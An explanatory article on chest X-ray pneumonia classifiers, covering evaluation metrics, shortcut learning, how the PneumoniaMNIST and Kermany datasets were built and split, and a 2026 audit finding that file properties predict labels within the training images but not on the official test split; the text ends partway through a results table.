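# Pneumonia detection from chest X-rays as a test of AI reliability

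## How an X-ray classifier for pneumonia works and how it is scored

Detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays is a common task in medical artificial intelligence. A program called a classifier receives a chest X-ray and returns either "pneumonia" or "normal". Researchers score the classifier by comparing its answers with the reference labels, which are the diagnoses given for the images in the dataset. Some classifiers have scored very well on this task and then much worse on X-rays from another hospital, so the task has become a test case for how much a high score shows about the reliability of a medical AI system.

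### Pneumonia and the chest X-ray

Pneumonia is a lung infection caused by viruses, bacteria or fungi. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Pneumonia in children* (2022), the small air sacs of the lungs fill with pus and fluid, which makes breathing painful and limits oxygen intake. Air lets more X-rays through than fluid does, so healthy lung appears dark on the image and infected lung often appears paler.

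*Preliminary report from the World Health Organisation Chest Radiography in Epidemiological Studies* (Mahomed, Fancourt and colleagues, 2017) defines several kinds of pale area on children's chest X-rays. Consolidation is a dense pale area that covers part or all of a lobe of the lung. Other infiltrates are fainter lines and patches in a lacy pattern, sometimes with small areas of collapsed lung that are hard to tell from consolidation in a child. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The WHO group wrote these definitions for vaccine trials, where false alarms obscure the result more than missed cases do, not for the care of individual patients.

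A pale area on a chest X-ray can have causes other than pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs from heart failure. To diagnose pneumonia, the American Thoracic Society's guideline for adults, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), requires signs and symptoms of infection as well as an image that confirms inflammation in the air sacs. Symptoms alone cannot distinguish pneumonia from other infections of the lower airways, and laboratory tests for the microbe miss many cases. Doctors still use those tests alongside the image. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises hospitals to consider blood and sputum cultures for adults with moderate or severe pneumonia.

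Young children are often diagnosed with pneumonia without an X-ray. Under the WHO criteria, a child under five with a cough or difficulty breathing has pneumonia if the child also breathes fast or the lower chest wall draws in with each breath. Diagnoses based on these criteria often do not match X-ray findings. Kazi, Hernstadt and colleagues (2022), in *The utility of chest x-ray and lung ultrasound*, reviewed studies from low- and middle-income countries and found normal X-rays in 24% to 72% of children who met a WHO definition of severe pneumonia. Some of those children probably had a different illness, such as bronchiolitis. But in one of the studies, which covered seven countries, pneumonia was judged the likely diagnosis in 52% of the children with severe symptoms and a normal X-ray.

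An American Thoracic Society panel pooled 11 studies of adults that compared X-rays with CT, a more accurate scan. X-rays detected a median of 70% of pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in a median of 55% of patients without it. The studies included only patients who went on to need a CT, in some cases because earlier images had conflicted, so these figures probably understate how accurate X-rays are in ordinary use. Still, a classifier that receives only the X-ray has only part of the evidence for the diagnosis, and doctors who read the same X-ray sometimes disagree.

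### Training on labelled images

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes this grid through many layers of calculations, each of which responds to patterns in the previous layer's output. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes the network as two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called features (1,024 in their network). A last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease between 0 and 1.

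The weights may be random at the start of training, in which case the answers are too. Researchers feed in images with known labels, and a formula called the loss measures how far each probability is from its label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For an image that shows pneumonia, the loss is about 0.1 if the network returns 0.9 and about 2.3 if it returns 0.1. An optimisation procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies what consolidation looks like, so the network can learn to use any pattern that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the lungs.

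Training from random weights takes a great many images, and labelled X-rays are expensive. Researchers therefore often start with a pretrained network, whose weights come from training on another task, frequently with ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs. They then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on X-rays. To reduce computation, they can freeze the encoder and adjust only the last layer, as Jabbour and colleagues did when they adapted a pneumonia network to detect heart failure. Pretraining does not always help, and the same paper cites work on photographs of the back of the eye in which ImageNet weights did no better than random ones.

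A network with millions of weights can fit its training images closely without learning anything that holds for new patients. Researchers therefore divide the data into a training set, used to fit the weights; a validation set, used to compare versions of the network and choose settings; and a test set, kept aside for the final score. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used 80%, 10% and 10% of their images for these sets. They split the images by patient, so that no person's X-rays fell into more than one set. Otherwise, a network could do well on a test image because the image resembled a training image of the same chest.

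The validation part exists because choosing a version of the classifier on the test images inflates its score. In one experiment in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) adapted classifiers to new collections and deliberately reported the best score that each reached on the evaluation images at any point in training. They wanted to know the most that adaptation could achieve, and they stated that the result does not estimate how a deployed system would perform. Other papers are not always as explicit about how they chose the version they report.

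### What the scores measure

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and each patient has one X-ray. The classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and answers "pneumonia" if the score is above a threshold its users choose. The table compares the classifier at two thresholds with a rule that always answers "pneumonia".

| | Correct among the 60 with pneumonia | Correct among the 40 without | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
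|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 54 | 30 | 84% | 90% | 75% | 0.825 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.8 | 42 | 38 | 80% | 70% | 95% | 0.825 |
| Always "pneumonia" | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy in the last row is 60% without any medical knowledge, because 60 of the 100 patients are ill. Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia images for which the answer is "pneumonia", and specificity is the share of normal images for which the answer is "normal". Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 regardless of how many patients are ill.

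Accuracy can also mislead in real data when most patients don't have pneumonia. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* includes counts for 111 people who had no respiratory symptoms but whose doctors suspected a lung infection. The X-ray reading matched the day-28 diagnosis for 4 of the 8 patients with pneumonia and 97 of the 103 without, an accuracy of 91%. Answering "no pneumonia" for everyone would have given 93% and missed all eight cases. Balanced accuracy more sensibly ranks the X-ray reading higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.5 for the fixed answer, though the 0.72 is very uncertain because it rests on only eight cases of pneumonia.

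Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example removes 8 false alarms and adds 12 missed cases. Balanced accuracy stays the same, but a doctor would not consider the two settings equally good. Rafferty and Rajan point out that a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The right threshold depends on how harmful each error is, which cannot be determined from the images.

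Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. The invented patients form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one pneumonia image and one normal image. If the pneumonia image scores higher in 2,160 of these pairs, with no ties, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores give about 0.5, as does giving every image the same score.

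AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If someone halved every score in the example, the AUROC would remain 0.90, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would never label an X-ray as pneumonia. The halved scores would also be badly calibrated, meaning that they would not match how often patients actually have pneumonia. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of patients with a score near 0.8 have pneumonia. Calibration matters when doctors act on the score itself. *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, a study of 718 outpatients, looked for scores that could place patients below a 10% risk of pneumonia, where further testing is not worthwhile, or above 40%, where treatment is worthwhile. A badly calibrated score would put patients on the wrong side of those cutoffs even if it ranked them perfectly.

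In that study, only 29 of the 718 patients (4%) received a diagnosis of pneumonia. This share, called the prevalence, affects how likely a positive answer is to be correct. In the invented example, 54 of the 64 "pneumonia" answers at the 0.5 threshold are correct, or 84%. If the classifier kept its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 75% among 1,000 outpatients, 40 of whom had pneumonia, it would flag 36 of those 40 and 240 of the other 960. Only 13% of its "pneumonia" answers would then be correct.

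### Shortcuts, distribution shift and external tests

That calculation assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting, but they often change. One reason is that a network can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of a hospital where patients with pacemakers are especially likely to have heart failure. A network trained there can lower its loss by detecting the pacemaker instead of an enlarged heart. This will improve its score on other patients from that hospital, and the weakness will appear only where pacemakers and heart failure are not correlated. They add that not every such correlation is harmful. Older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia, so signs of age in an image may remain useful at other hospitals.

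Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and those it is tested or used on. It can lower a model's score even if the model relies on no shortcut. Two of the collections Hossain and colleagues used show how large the difference can be. One consists of adult X-rays from routine care at Stanford. The other comes from clinics in rural Bangladesh, where staff used portable analogue machines to X-ray children aged 3 to 35 months lying on their backs. Moving a model from the first collection to the second changes the patients' bodies, their position and the equipment.

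An external test, which uses images from a hospital or collection that played no part in training, can show how much this matters. Rafferty and Rajan trained ResNet50, a common network, on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, and set its thresholds using CheXpert's validation images. On CheXpert's test images, the network had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79%. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, sensitivity was 90% but specificity was only 32%, so the network flagged most of the images without the condition in question. The AUROC also fell, from 0.83 to 0.56, so a better threshold could not have recovered much of the lost performance. These figures are averages over six categories, including pneumonia.

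Performance can drop less on external images when the task is detecting pneumonia alone. Hossain and colleagues trained classifiers on each of five collections and tested them, unchanged, on each of the other four. The mean AUROC across the twenty pairings was 0.83. An external test alone cannot show why performance dropped, because a shortcut that stopped working and an unfamiliar type of image can produce the same score.

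### Why this task became a common test

Part of the explanation is that several large collections of chest X-rays are public and researchers can reduce each to two classes, which makes training simple and scores easy to compare. The Kermany collection of 5,856 children's X-rays from Guangzhou came with two classes and an official test split. Its miniature version, PneumoniaMNIST, is small enough to use on a student's laptop.

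WHO estimates that pneumonia killed 740,180 children under five in 2019, or 14% of all deaths at that age. According to newer United Nations estimates in UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), pneumonia accounted for 16% of the 2.6 million deaths between the ages of 1 and 59 months in 2024 and 11% of the 2.3 million deaths of newborns, or roughly 670,000 deaths in total. Hossain and colleagues argue that automated reading of X-rays could help because trained readers are scarce where most of these children live. But a classifier cannot help a child who never gets an X-ray, and Kazi and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the world's population has no access to imaging facilities.

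## How PneumoniaMNIST was made from children's X-rays

PneumoniaMNIST is made from the Kermany collection, which Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018 with a paper in *Cell*, *Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning*. Other groups have since divided the X-rays in new ways and, for PneumoniaMNIST, shrunk them so much that most of the detail is lost. The meaning of a score therefore depends on which version the researchers used and which images they tested on.

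### The Kermany collection

The X-rays show patients aged one to five at Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, where doctors ordered the images as part of routine care. *Neural architecture search for pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays*, a later paper that used the images, reports that the team preparing them first removed unreadable or low-quality scans. Two expert physicians then labeled each remaining image as pneumonia or normal, and a third expert checked the labels. According to *Leveraging Machine Learning for Early Detection of Lung Diseases* (2025), the third expert checked only the images used for evaluation. Removing poor scans probably makes the task easier than hospital work, because hospitals also have to deal with poor images.

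Hossain and colleagues count 1,583 normal images and 4,273 pneumonia images in the collection. Pneumonia images therefore make up 73% of it, whereas 4% of the 718 outpatients in the study described earlier had pneumonia.

The pneumonia images include bacterial and viral cases. *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia* (2026) lists 2,538 bacterial and 1,345 viral images, which together make up the pneumonia images in the training part. According to the university's announcement of the 2018 paper, carried by Medical Xpress (2018), bacterial pneumonia tends to be more serious and requires immediate antibiotics. PneumoniaMNIST merges the two types into one class, so even a perfect score on it would not show that a classifier can tell which children need antibiotics.

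### Three versions with the same test images

The Kermany release had a training part and a testing part. Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and hold machine-learning contests, hosts a copy that also has a small validation part. PneumoniaMNIST has a larger one.

| Version | Training | Validation | Training and validation together | Official test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kermany release | 5,232 | none | 5,232 | 624 |
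| Kaggle copy | 5,216 | 16 | 5,232 | 624 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 | 524 | 5,232 | 624 |

The matching totals indicate that both validation sets came from the original training images and that the official test split stayed intact. Scores on the 624 test images in the Kaggle copy and in PneumoniaMNIST are therefore based on the same X-rays, though at very different sizes.

The Kaggle validation set contains eight normal and eight pneumonia images. Each image accounts for 6.25 percentage points of accuracy, which is too coarse for choosing between versions of a network. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) calls this set insufficient and instead divides the 5,216 training images into 4,172 for training, 521 for validation and 523 for testing. The new validation set is large enough to use, but the new test images come from the original training set, so scores on them are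 not comparable with scores on the official test set, which a 2026 audit found to differ systematically from the training images.

Pneumonia is also more common in the original training images (74%) than in the official test split (62.5%). A model that always answered "pneumonia" would therefore have an accuracy of 62.5% on PneumoniaMNIST.

Papers often describe these versions inaccurately. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance in Classifying Pneumonia from Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) gives the total as 5,863 images, as do some other sources, but the three parts it lists add up to 5,856. *Taylor-Series Expanded Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) gives the proportions of PneumoniaMNIST as 70:20:10, but its image counts work out to about 80:9:11. These errors do not affect the scores, but readers have to check the number of test images to know which test set a paper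 used.

### From a full X-ray to 784 pixels

MedMNIST is a family of medical image datasets modelled on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* (Yang, Shi and colleagues) presented the first version, which had ten datasets, including PneumoniaMNIST. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) described the second, which has twelve datasets of two-dimensional images and six of three-dimensional images. PneumoniaMNIST's training, validation and test sets are the same size in both versions. OCTMNIST, another MedMNIST dataset, also comes from the Kermany release and contains 109,309 retinal scans.

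The original X-rays range from 384 to 2,916 pixels along one side and from 127 to 2,713 along the other. The MedMNIST team cropped each image to a central square as wide as the image's shorter side. They then shrank the square to 28 × 28 pixels by cubic spline interpolation, which fits smooth curves to the original brightness values and takes the new values from those curves.

Suppose an X-ray is 1,400 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels tall. The crop removes 200 columns of pixels from each side, 29% of the image in total. If the child fills the frame, the crop may cut off the outer edges of the lungs. The resizing then reduces the remaining million pixels to 784, so each new pixel replaces a square of about 36 × 36 original ones. If the cropped image covers 20 centimetres of the child's body from side to side, each new pixel covers about 7 millimetres.

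Consolidation that fills a whole lobe can still appear as a pale patch several pixels across. The fine lines of other infiltrates are much thinner than 7 millimetres, so at most they slightly change the brightness of an area. A thin layer of fluid beside the lung may vanish. Yang and colleagues warn that images this small may not be enough to capture different diseases. *Neural architecture search for pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays* used the same X-rays at 128 × 128 pixels and describes the signs of pneumonia as clearly visible at that size.

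In January 2024 the MedMNIST team released MedMNIST+, which includes versions of the 2D images at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 224 × 224 pixels. The project's data record, *18x Standardized Datasets for 2D and 3D Biomedical Image Classification* (2024), proposes them as a standard test for medical foundation models, large networks adaptable to many tasks.

In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024), Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues trained a range of networks on all twelve 2D datasets at all four image sizes. Average accuracy rose with image size up to about 128 × 128 pixels. Increasing the size to 224 × 224 improved accuracy little, and in some cases lowered it. These averages also cover skin photographs, retinal scans and tissue slides, so they do not show how much detail a classifier needs to detect pneumonia.

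### What the makers intended

The first MedMNIST paper proposes the collection for teaching, for trying out ideas quickly and for testing tools that build models automatically. Both papers state that the data are not for clinical use. The fixed parts let researchers compare methods on identical images, and the uniform format lets people without medical training work with the data. TensorFlow's *MedMNIST Pneumonia Dataset* lists PneumoniaMNIST at 3.66 MiB, about the size of one phone photo.

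Giving up detail is reasonable for these purposes. Doerrich and colleagues found that networks ranked in largely the same order of performance at every image size, which supports using small images for a first comparison.

In *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025) used the data to compare ordinary training on labelled images with self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels. They tested four medical tasks, including pneumonia detection, and repeated the training many times from different random starting points. The training sets for pneumonia averaged 1,214 images. Ordinary training performed better in most of the experiments with small training sets. This result is about training methods and doesn't depend on whether any of the networks were fit for hospital use.

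The 2025 paper on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a newer type of neural network, uses PneumoniaMNIST and a breast ultrasound dataset to assess robustness in classifying disease. The networks are trained separately on each dataset and tested on other images from it. A good result shows that the method can learn more than one kind of image, but it is no evidence that a trained pneumonia classifier would work at another hospital, because all the X-rays come from Guangzhou.

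### Scores on the official test split

Yang and colleagues published baseline scores for seven set-ups, each averaged over at least three runs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. The last three rows of the table show scores for tools that choose a model and its settings automatically.

| Method | Image size in pixels | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28 × 28 | 0.944 | 85.4% |
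| ResNet-18 | 28 × 28, enlarged to 224 × 224 | 0.956 | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 28 × 28 | 0.948 | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 28 × 28, enlarged to 224 × 224 | 0.962 | 88.4% |
| auto-sklearn | 28 × 28 | 0.942 | 85.5% |
| AutoKeras | 28 × 28 | 0.947 | 87.8% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 28 × 28 | 0.991 | 94.6% |

The team made the larger images by enlarging the 28 × 28 ones, which cannot restore lost detail. ResNet-50 still scored three percentage points higher with the enlarged images, a difference of about 19 of the 624 test images. The gain must come from the way the network processes a larger grid or from chance, which could have some effect in a test of this size.

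Auto-sklearn surprisingly matched both ResNets at 28 × 28, even though it received each image as a plain list of 784 brightness values, with no indication of which pixels were neighbours. Averaged over all twelve datasets, its accuracy was only 72%, against 82% for the ResNets. Separating the two classes in PneumoniaMNIST therefore seems to depend largely on a rough pattern of light and dark and to require little information about shapes. That pattern may come from diseased lungs or from differences in how the hospital took or processed the images, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

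Google AutoML Vision got about 590 images right, compared with about 552 for the next best set-up. It had no such lead on the other datasets, and its average accuracy over all twelve was slightly below that of the ResNets. The tool is a commercial product whose workings are not public, so outsiders cannot easily find out why it did so well on these X-rays.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) used the original X-ray files instead of the miniature version. It tested eight pretrained networks on 618 of the 624 official test images, after removing exact duplicates, and reported AUROCs between 0.893 and 0.974. ResNet-50 scored 0.949, almost the same as the 0.948 in the 2021 baselines, and ResNet-18 scored 0.909, lower than its 0.944 there. The two papers trained their networks differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of image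 size. But the later work shows no clear benefit from starting with pretrained networks and more detailed images.

The best network by AUROC, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, had an accuracy of 85.8%. With a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 62.6%, it found almost every pneumonia but wrongly flagged more than a third of the normal X-rays. The 2021 baselines may have had the same problem. An accuracy of 85.4% means about 533 correct answers, which a classifier could reach by correctly identifying 388 of the 390 pneumonia images and only 145 of the 234 normal ones, or by doing about equally well on both classes. Yang and colleagues reported only accuracy and AUROC because, they said, none of their datasets was severely imbalanced. Readers therefore cannot tell which kind of classifier they had.

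### Whether each child's images stayed together

Some children have more than one X-ray in the Kermany collection, so splitting the images without grouping them by patient could put X-rays of the same child in both the training and validation sets and raise the validation score. This would not directly inflate the test score, because the MedMNIST team split only the original training images and left the official test split unchanged.

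There is little evidence on whether the team kept each child's images together. Yang and colleagues say they divided images by patient only in describing source datasets that had no official split. For the Kermany images, they give a nine-to-one ratio and do not mention patients. Espis and colleagues state that PneumoniaMNIST keeps all images of a child in one part. Users cannot readily confirm this from the dataset, which contains images and labels but no filenames. The original filenames include an identifier for the patient or study, which Vangala and colleagues used to build their own validation part that shared no patients with the training part.

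*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) gives a reason not to take MedMNIST's division by patient on trust. The paper audits DermaMNIST, the skin dataset in MedMNIST. The source of DermaMNIST had no official split, so the MedMNIST team's promise to divide images by patient applied to it. Its 10,015 images show only 7,470 different skin lesions, because doctors photographed many lesions from several angles or at several magnifications. Abhishek and colleagues obtained the filenames for each part of the split from the MedMNIST team and looked for lesions that appeared in more than one part.

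They found 641 lesions in both the training and test parts, 332 in both training and validation, and 113 in both validation and test. Each of these counts includes the 40 lesions that were in all three parts. Counting each lesion once gives 1,006, or 13% of the total.

The auditors then moved every image of an affected lesion into a single part. After this correction, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on 28 × 28 images rose from 73.5% to 82.5%. The correction also enlarged the training part and changed which images remained for testing, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the overlap. The auditors also built a harder version with test images from a separate collection, and accuracy on it was 67.6%. The overlap makes the original scores unreliable, but these figures do not show whether it raised or lowered them, or by how much.

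PneumoniaMNIST is less exposed to this problem because its test images were already separate when the MedMNIST team received them. Vangala and colleagues also looked for copies shared between the original training and test images. They reduced each X-ray to 64 × 64 pixels and measured how closely the brightness patterns matched. At their main cutoff, no official test image was nearly identical to a training image, and a looser cutoff flagged 14 of the 624 test images for inspection by eye. This search is good at finding copies of one picture, but it could miss two different X-rays of the same child, taken weeks apart or in a different position.

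### Tests with damaged images

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) tested how well classifiers perform when image quality drops. They damaged the 224 × 224 version of the test images in ways that can occur when hospitals take, process or store X-rays. For PneumoniaMNIST, they used blur, file compression, coarse pixels, four kinds of random noise, and shifts up and down in brightness, contrast and gamma (a setting that lightens or darkens the mid-greys). They applied each kind of damage at five strengths.

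A ResNet-18 without any special training had an AUROC of 0.847 on the damaged PneumoniaMNIST images. In the 2021 baselines, the same type of network reached 0.944 to 0.956 on undamaged images. The training differed, so the gap of about 0.1 is only a rough measure of how much the damage lowered performance.

Di Salvo and colleagues then added damaged images to the training. When the network trained on all the kinds of damage that appeared in the test, its AUROC rose to 0.973. Because the network had already seen every kind of damage in that test, the researchers also ran a stricter version with categories of damage that were absent from training, and the AUROC was 0.926. RandAugment, a general method that changes training images at random without using medical knowledge, did slightly better at 0.934. For these X-rays, then, the tailored damage helped mainly when the researchers knew in advance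 what kind of damage to expect.

MedMNIST-C alters only the image quality, while the children, the hospital and the labels stay the same. Even that changed the ranking of the networks. Averaged over all twelve datasets, VGG16, an older convolutional network, had the highest balanced accuracy on clean images, at 0.805, but fell to 0.659 on damaged ones. ViT-B/16 scored slightly lower on clean images, at 0.789, but fell only to 0.720.

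## A 2026 audit: predicting the diagnosis from the file without seeing the image

The baseline scores on PneumoniaMNIST do not show whether the two classes differ because of diseased lungs or because of how the images were taken and processed. In September 2026, Vangala and colleagues trained a model on file properties such as image width and file size, without giving it the images. The model was almost always right on the images released for training, which make up most of the Kermany collection, but it did no better than guessing on the official test split.

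The paper, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also measures how much a score depends on the threshold, calibration and choice of network. Its main figure for the difference between networks does not match its results table, which weakens some of its conclusions but not others.

### The file-only test

A program can read some information from an image file without decoding the picture. Vangala and colleagues gave their model the image's width and height in pixels, their ratio, the file size, the bytes per pixel, the image mode (for example greyscale or colour) and the JPEG quantisation tables. JPEG compression saves space by rounding away fine detail, and these tables record how coarse the rounding was. Different software and quality settings often use different tables, so different tables can be a sign that two groups of images were processed differently.

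The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers first tested it by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training images into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.992. They then trained the model on all the training images and tested it on the official test split, where balanced accuracy was 0.496, which is chance level.

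Image size probably explains some of the success within the training images. *Identification of pneumonia on chest x-ray images through machine learning* (2023) lists the dimensions for each class. Normal images measure 912 to 2,916 pixels along one side and 496 to 2,713 along the other, while pneumonia images measure 384 to 2,772 and 127 to 2,304. Pneumonia images can be much smaller, but the ranges overlap too much to explain a score of 0.992 alone. The typical sizes within those ranges must differ, or the model must have combined size with other properties. Vangala and colleagues do not report which properties mattered most.

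In SciProfiles' *Multi-Channel Based Image Processing Scheme for Pneumonia Identification* (2022), an online discussion of a paper that used the same X-rays, a reader had already pointed out that image sizes differed between the classes. The reader suspected that this difference affected other image features and misled any model trained on them, but did not include an experiment, as the 2026 audit later did.

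The rule linking file properties to the diagnosis no longer held on the official test split, where the model's balanced accuracy was 0.496. It is unclear from this score alone whether the model called nearly every test image pneumonia or made errors of both kinds.

### Why a pooled re-split rewards the shortcut

Many papers on the Kermany collection use a pooled re-split, which merges all the images and divides them again at random. Of the 5,856 images, 5,232 (89%) come from the original training set, so about 89% of a new test set will too. In those images, file properties are almost enough to identify the diagnosis.

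The audit includes no file-only score for a pooled re-split, but a rough estimate is possible. If the model kept its balanced accuracy of 0.992 on images from the original training part and 0.496 on the rest, its balanced accuracy on the new test part would be between about 0.92 and 0.95, depending on which class it got wrong. The true figure would probably be higher, because the model would also train on some of the official test images and could learn the pattern in their files. A network that detected traces of the same processing in the pixels could benefit in the same way.

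Vangala and colleagues compare their own score with two published ones. Stephen, Sain and colleagues (2019) reported the first, 93.7%, in *An Efficient Deep Learning Approach to Pneumonia Classification in Healthcare*, after training a small convolutional network from random weights. They split all 5,856 images into 3,722 for training and 2,134 for validation, with no separate test set, so the score is a validation accuracy. It also followed heavy tuning. They ran the experiments ten times and reported only the result they considered most valid, and they tried five image sizes and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. Some of the score may come from this selection rather than from pooling the images.

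The second score comes from Kundu, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumonia detection in chest X-ray images*. They combined three pretrained networks, tested them by five-fold cross-validation on the pooled images and reported an accuracy of 98.8%. On a collection from the Radiological Society of North America, the same method was 86.9% accurate. The Kermany images may have contained a shortcut that the other collection lacked, or the other X-rays may have been harder to classify.

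The best argument for pooling is that the official split may not keep each child's images together. Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, found some patient identifiers in both the training and test sets. They merged the images and divided them again so that each patient appeared in only one set. Seven pretrained networks then had accuracies of 96% to 98%. Their concern was reasonable, but such an overlap should raise scores on the official test split, and those scores are lower than the ones from pooled data. Dividing the images by patient also doesn't remove a difference between the two classes' files, because that difference holds across patients.

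*Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays*, the 2026 paper that took its 523 test images from the original training part, reports that a fine-tuned ResNet-50 made only three errors. Vangala and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50, but tested it on the official split.

| Paper | Classifier | Images behind the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen and colleagues | Small network trained from scratch | Pooled re-split | 93.7% |
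| Kundu and colleagues | Three pretrained networks combined | Pooled cross-validation | 98.8% |
| Shahi and Bagale | ResNet-18 | Pooled re-split by patient | 98% |
| *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* | ResNet-50 | Part of the original training images | 99.4% |
| Vangala and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Official test split | 85.8% |
| Vangala and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Official test split | about 87% |
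| Vangala and colleagues | Small network trained from scratch | Official test split | about 74% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. The classifiers, training methods and thresholds differ between papers, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the choice of test images. The ResNet-50 tested on the official split did much worse than the one tested on images from the training part, almost entirely because it mistook more normal X-rays for pneumonia. Its specificity was 67.1%, compared with 99.3% for the other network, while their sensitivities were similar, at 98.4% and 99.5%.

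### How the official test images differ

If the official test split were a random sample of the same X-rays, nobody could tell its images apart from the training images. Vangala and colleagues checked this with a partition test. They passed every image through a pretrained ResNet-50 whose weights they left unchanged, then trained a logistic regression model on the resulting features to predict whether an image came from the training part or the official test split. They scored each image with a version of the logistic regression model that had not trained on it.

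The AUROC was 0.697, whereas 0.5 would mean the two parts were indistinguishable. When the researchers shuffled the labels recording which part each image came from, the AUROC fell to 0.503, so the method did not find differences where none existed. As another control, they compared their own training and validation images, both taken from the original training part, and got 0.542.

Pneumonia is more common in the training part, so the mix of classes could explain some of the overall difference. The researchers therefore repeated the test within each class. The AUROC was 0.664 for pneumonia images and 0.898 for normal ones. Their distance measure implies that the model could assign about 81% of normal images to the correct part, with both parts weighted equally, compared with 60% for pneumonia images and 53% for the control.

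The features in this test come from pixels, so an image network can detect the difference. Its cause is unknown, and the released data do not include the information needed to determine it. The hospital may have taken the normal test images with another machine, or someone may have selected or processed them differently.

Vangala and colleagues also looked for duplicates, because copied images can distort a comparison between training and test scores. Their main search for near-copies, described earlier, found none shared between the training and test parts. They found exact copies within each part and removed 26 training images and six test images. Perceptual hashing, a common alternative, compares short codes that summarise each image's layout. It flagged about 93% of the test images, because most chest X-rays have nearly the same layout. An auditor who relied on it would have wrongly concluded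 that the split was badly contaminated.

The second version of the eye scans that Kermany and colleagues released alongside the X-rays had a 92% overlap between the training and test scans, according to *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022). The third version had no overlap, and scores fell when the researchers used it.

The official test split of the X-rays thus tests, apparently unintentionally, whether a classifier can cope with a shift. This makes it more demanding than a pooled re-split, but it is still much weaker evidence than an external test because all the children attended the same medical centre. A low score is also hard to interpret while the cause of the shift is unknown.

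### False alarms and the choice of threshold

The table shows results for the eight pretrained networks that Vangala and colleagues tested on the official test split. The first column of scores is for networks with a frozen encoder. The other columns are for the fully fine-tuned versions and show averages over three training runs.

| Network | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, validation threshold | Specificity, validation threshold |
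|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.768 | 56.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.709 | 0.828 | 67.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.642 | 0.784 | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.679 | 0.775 | 55.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.820 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.742 | 0.811 | 62.6% |
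| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.809 | 62.3% |

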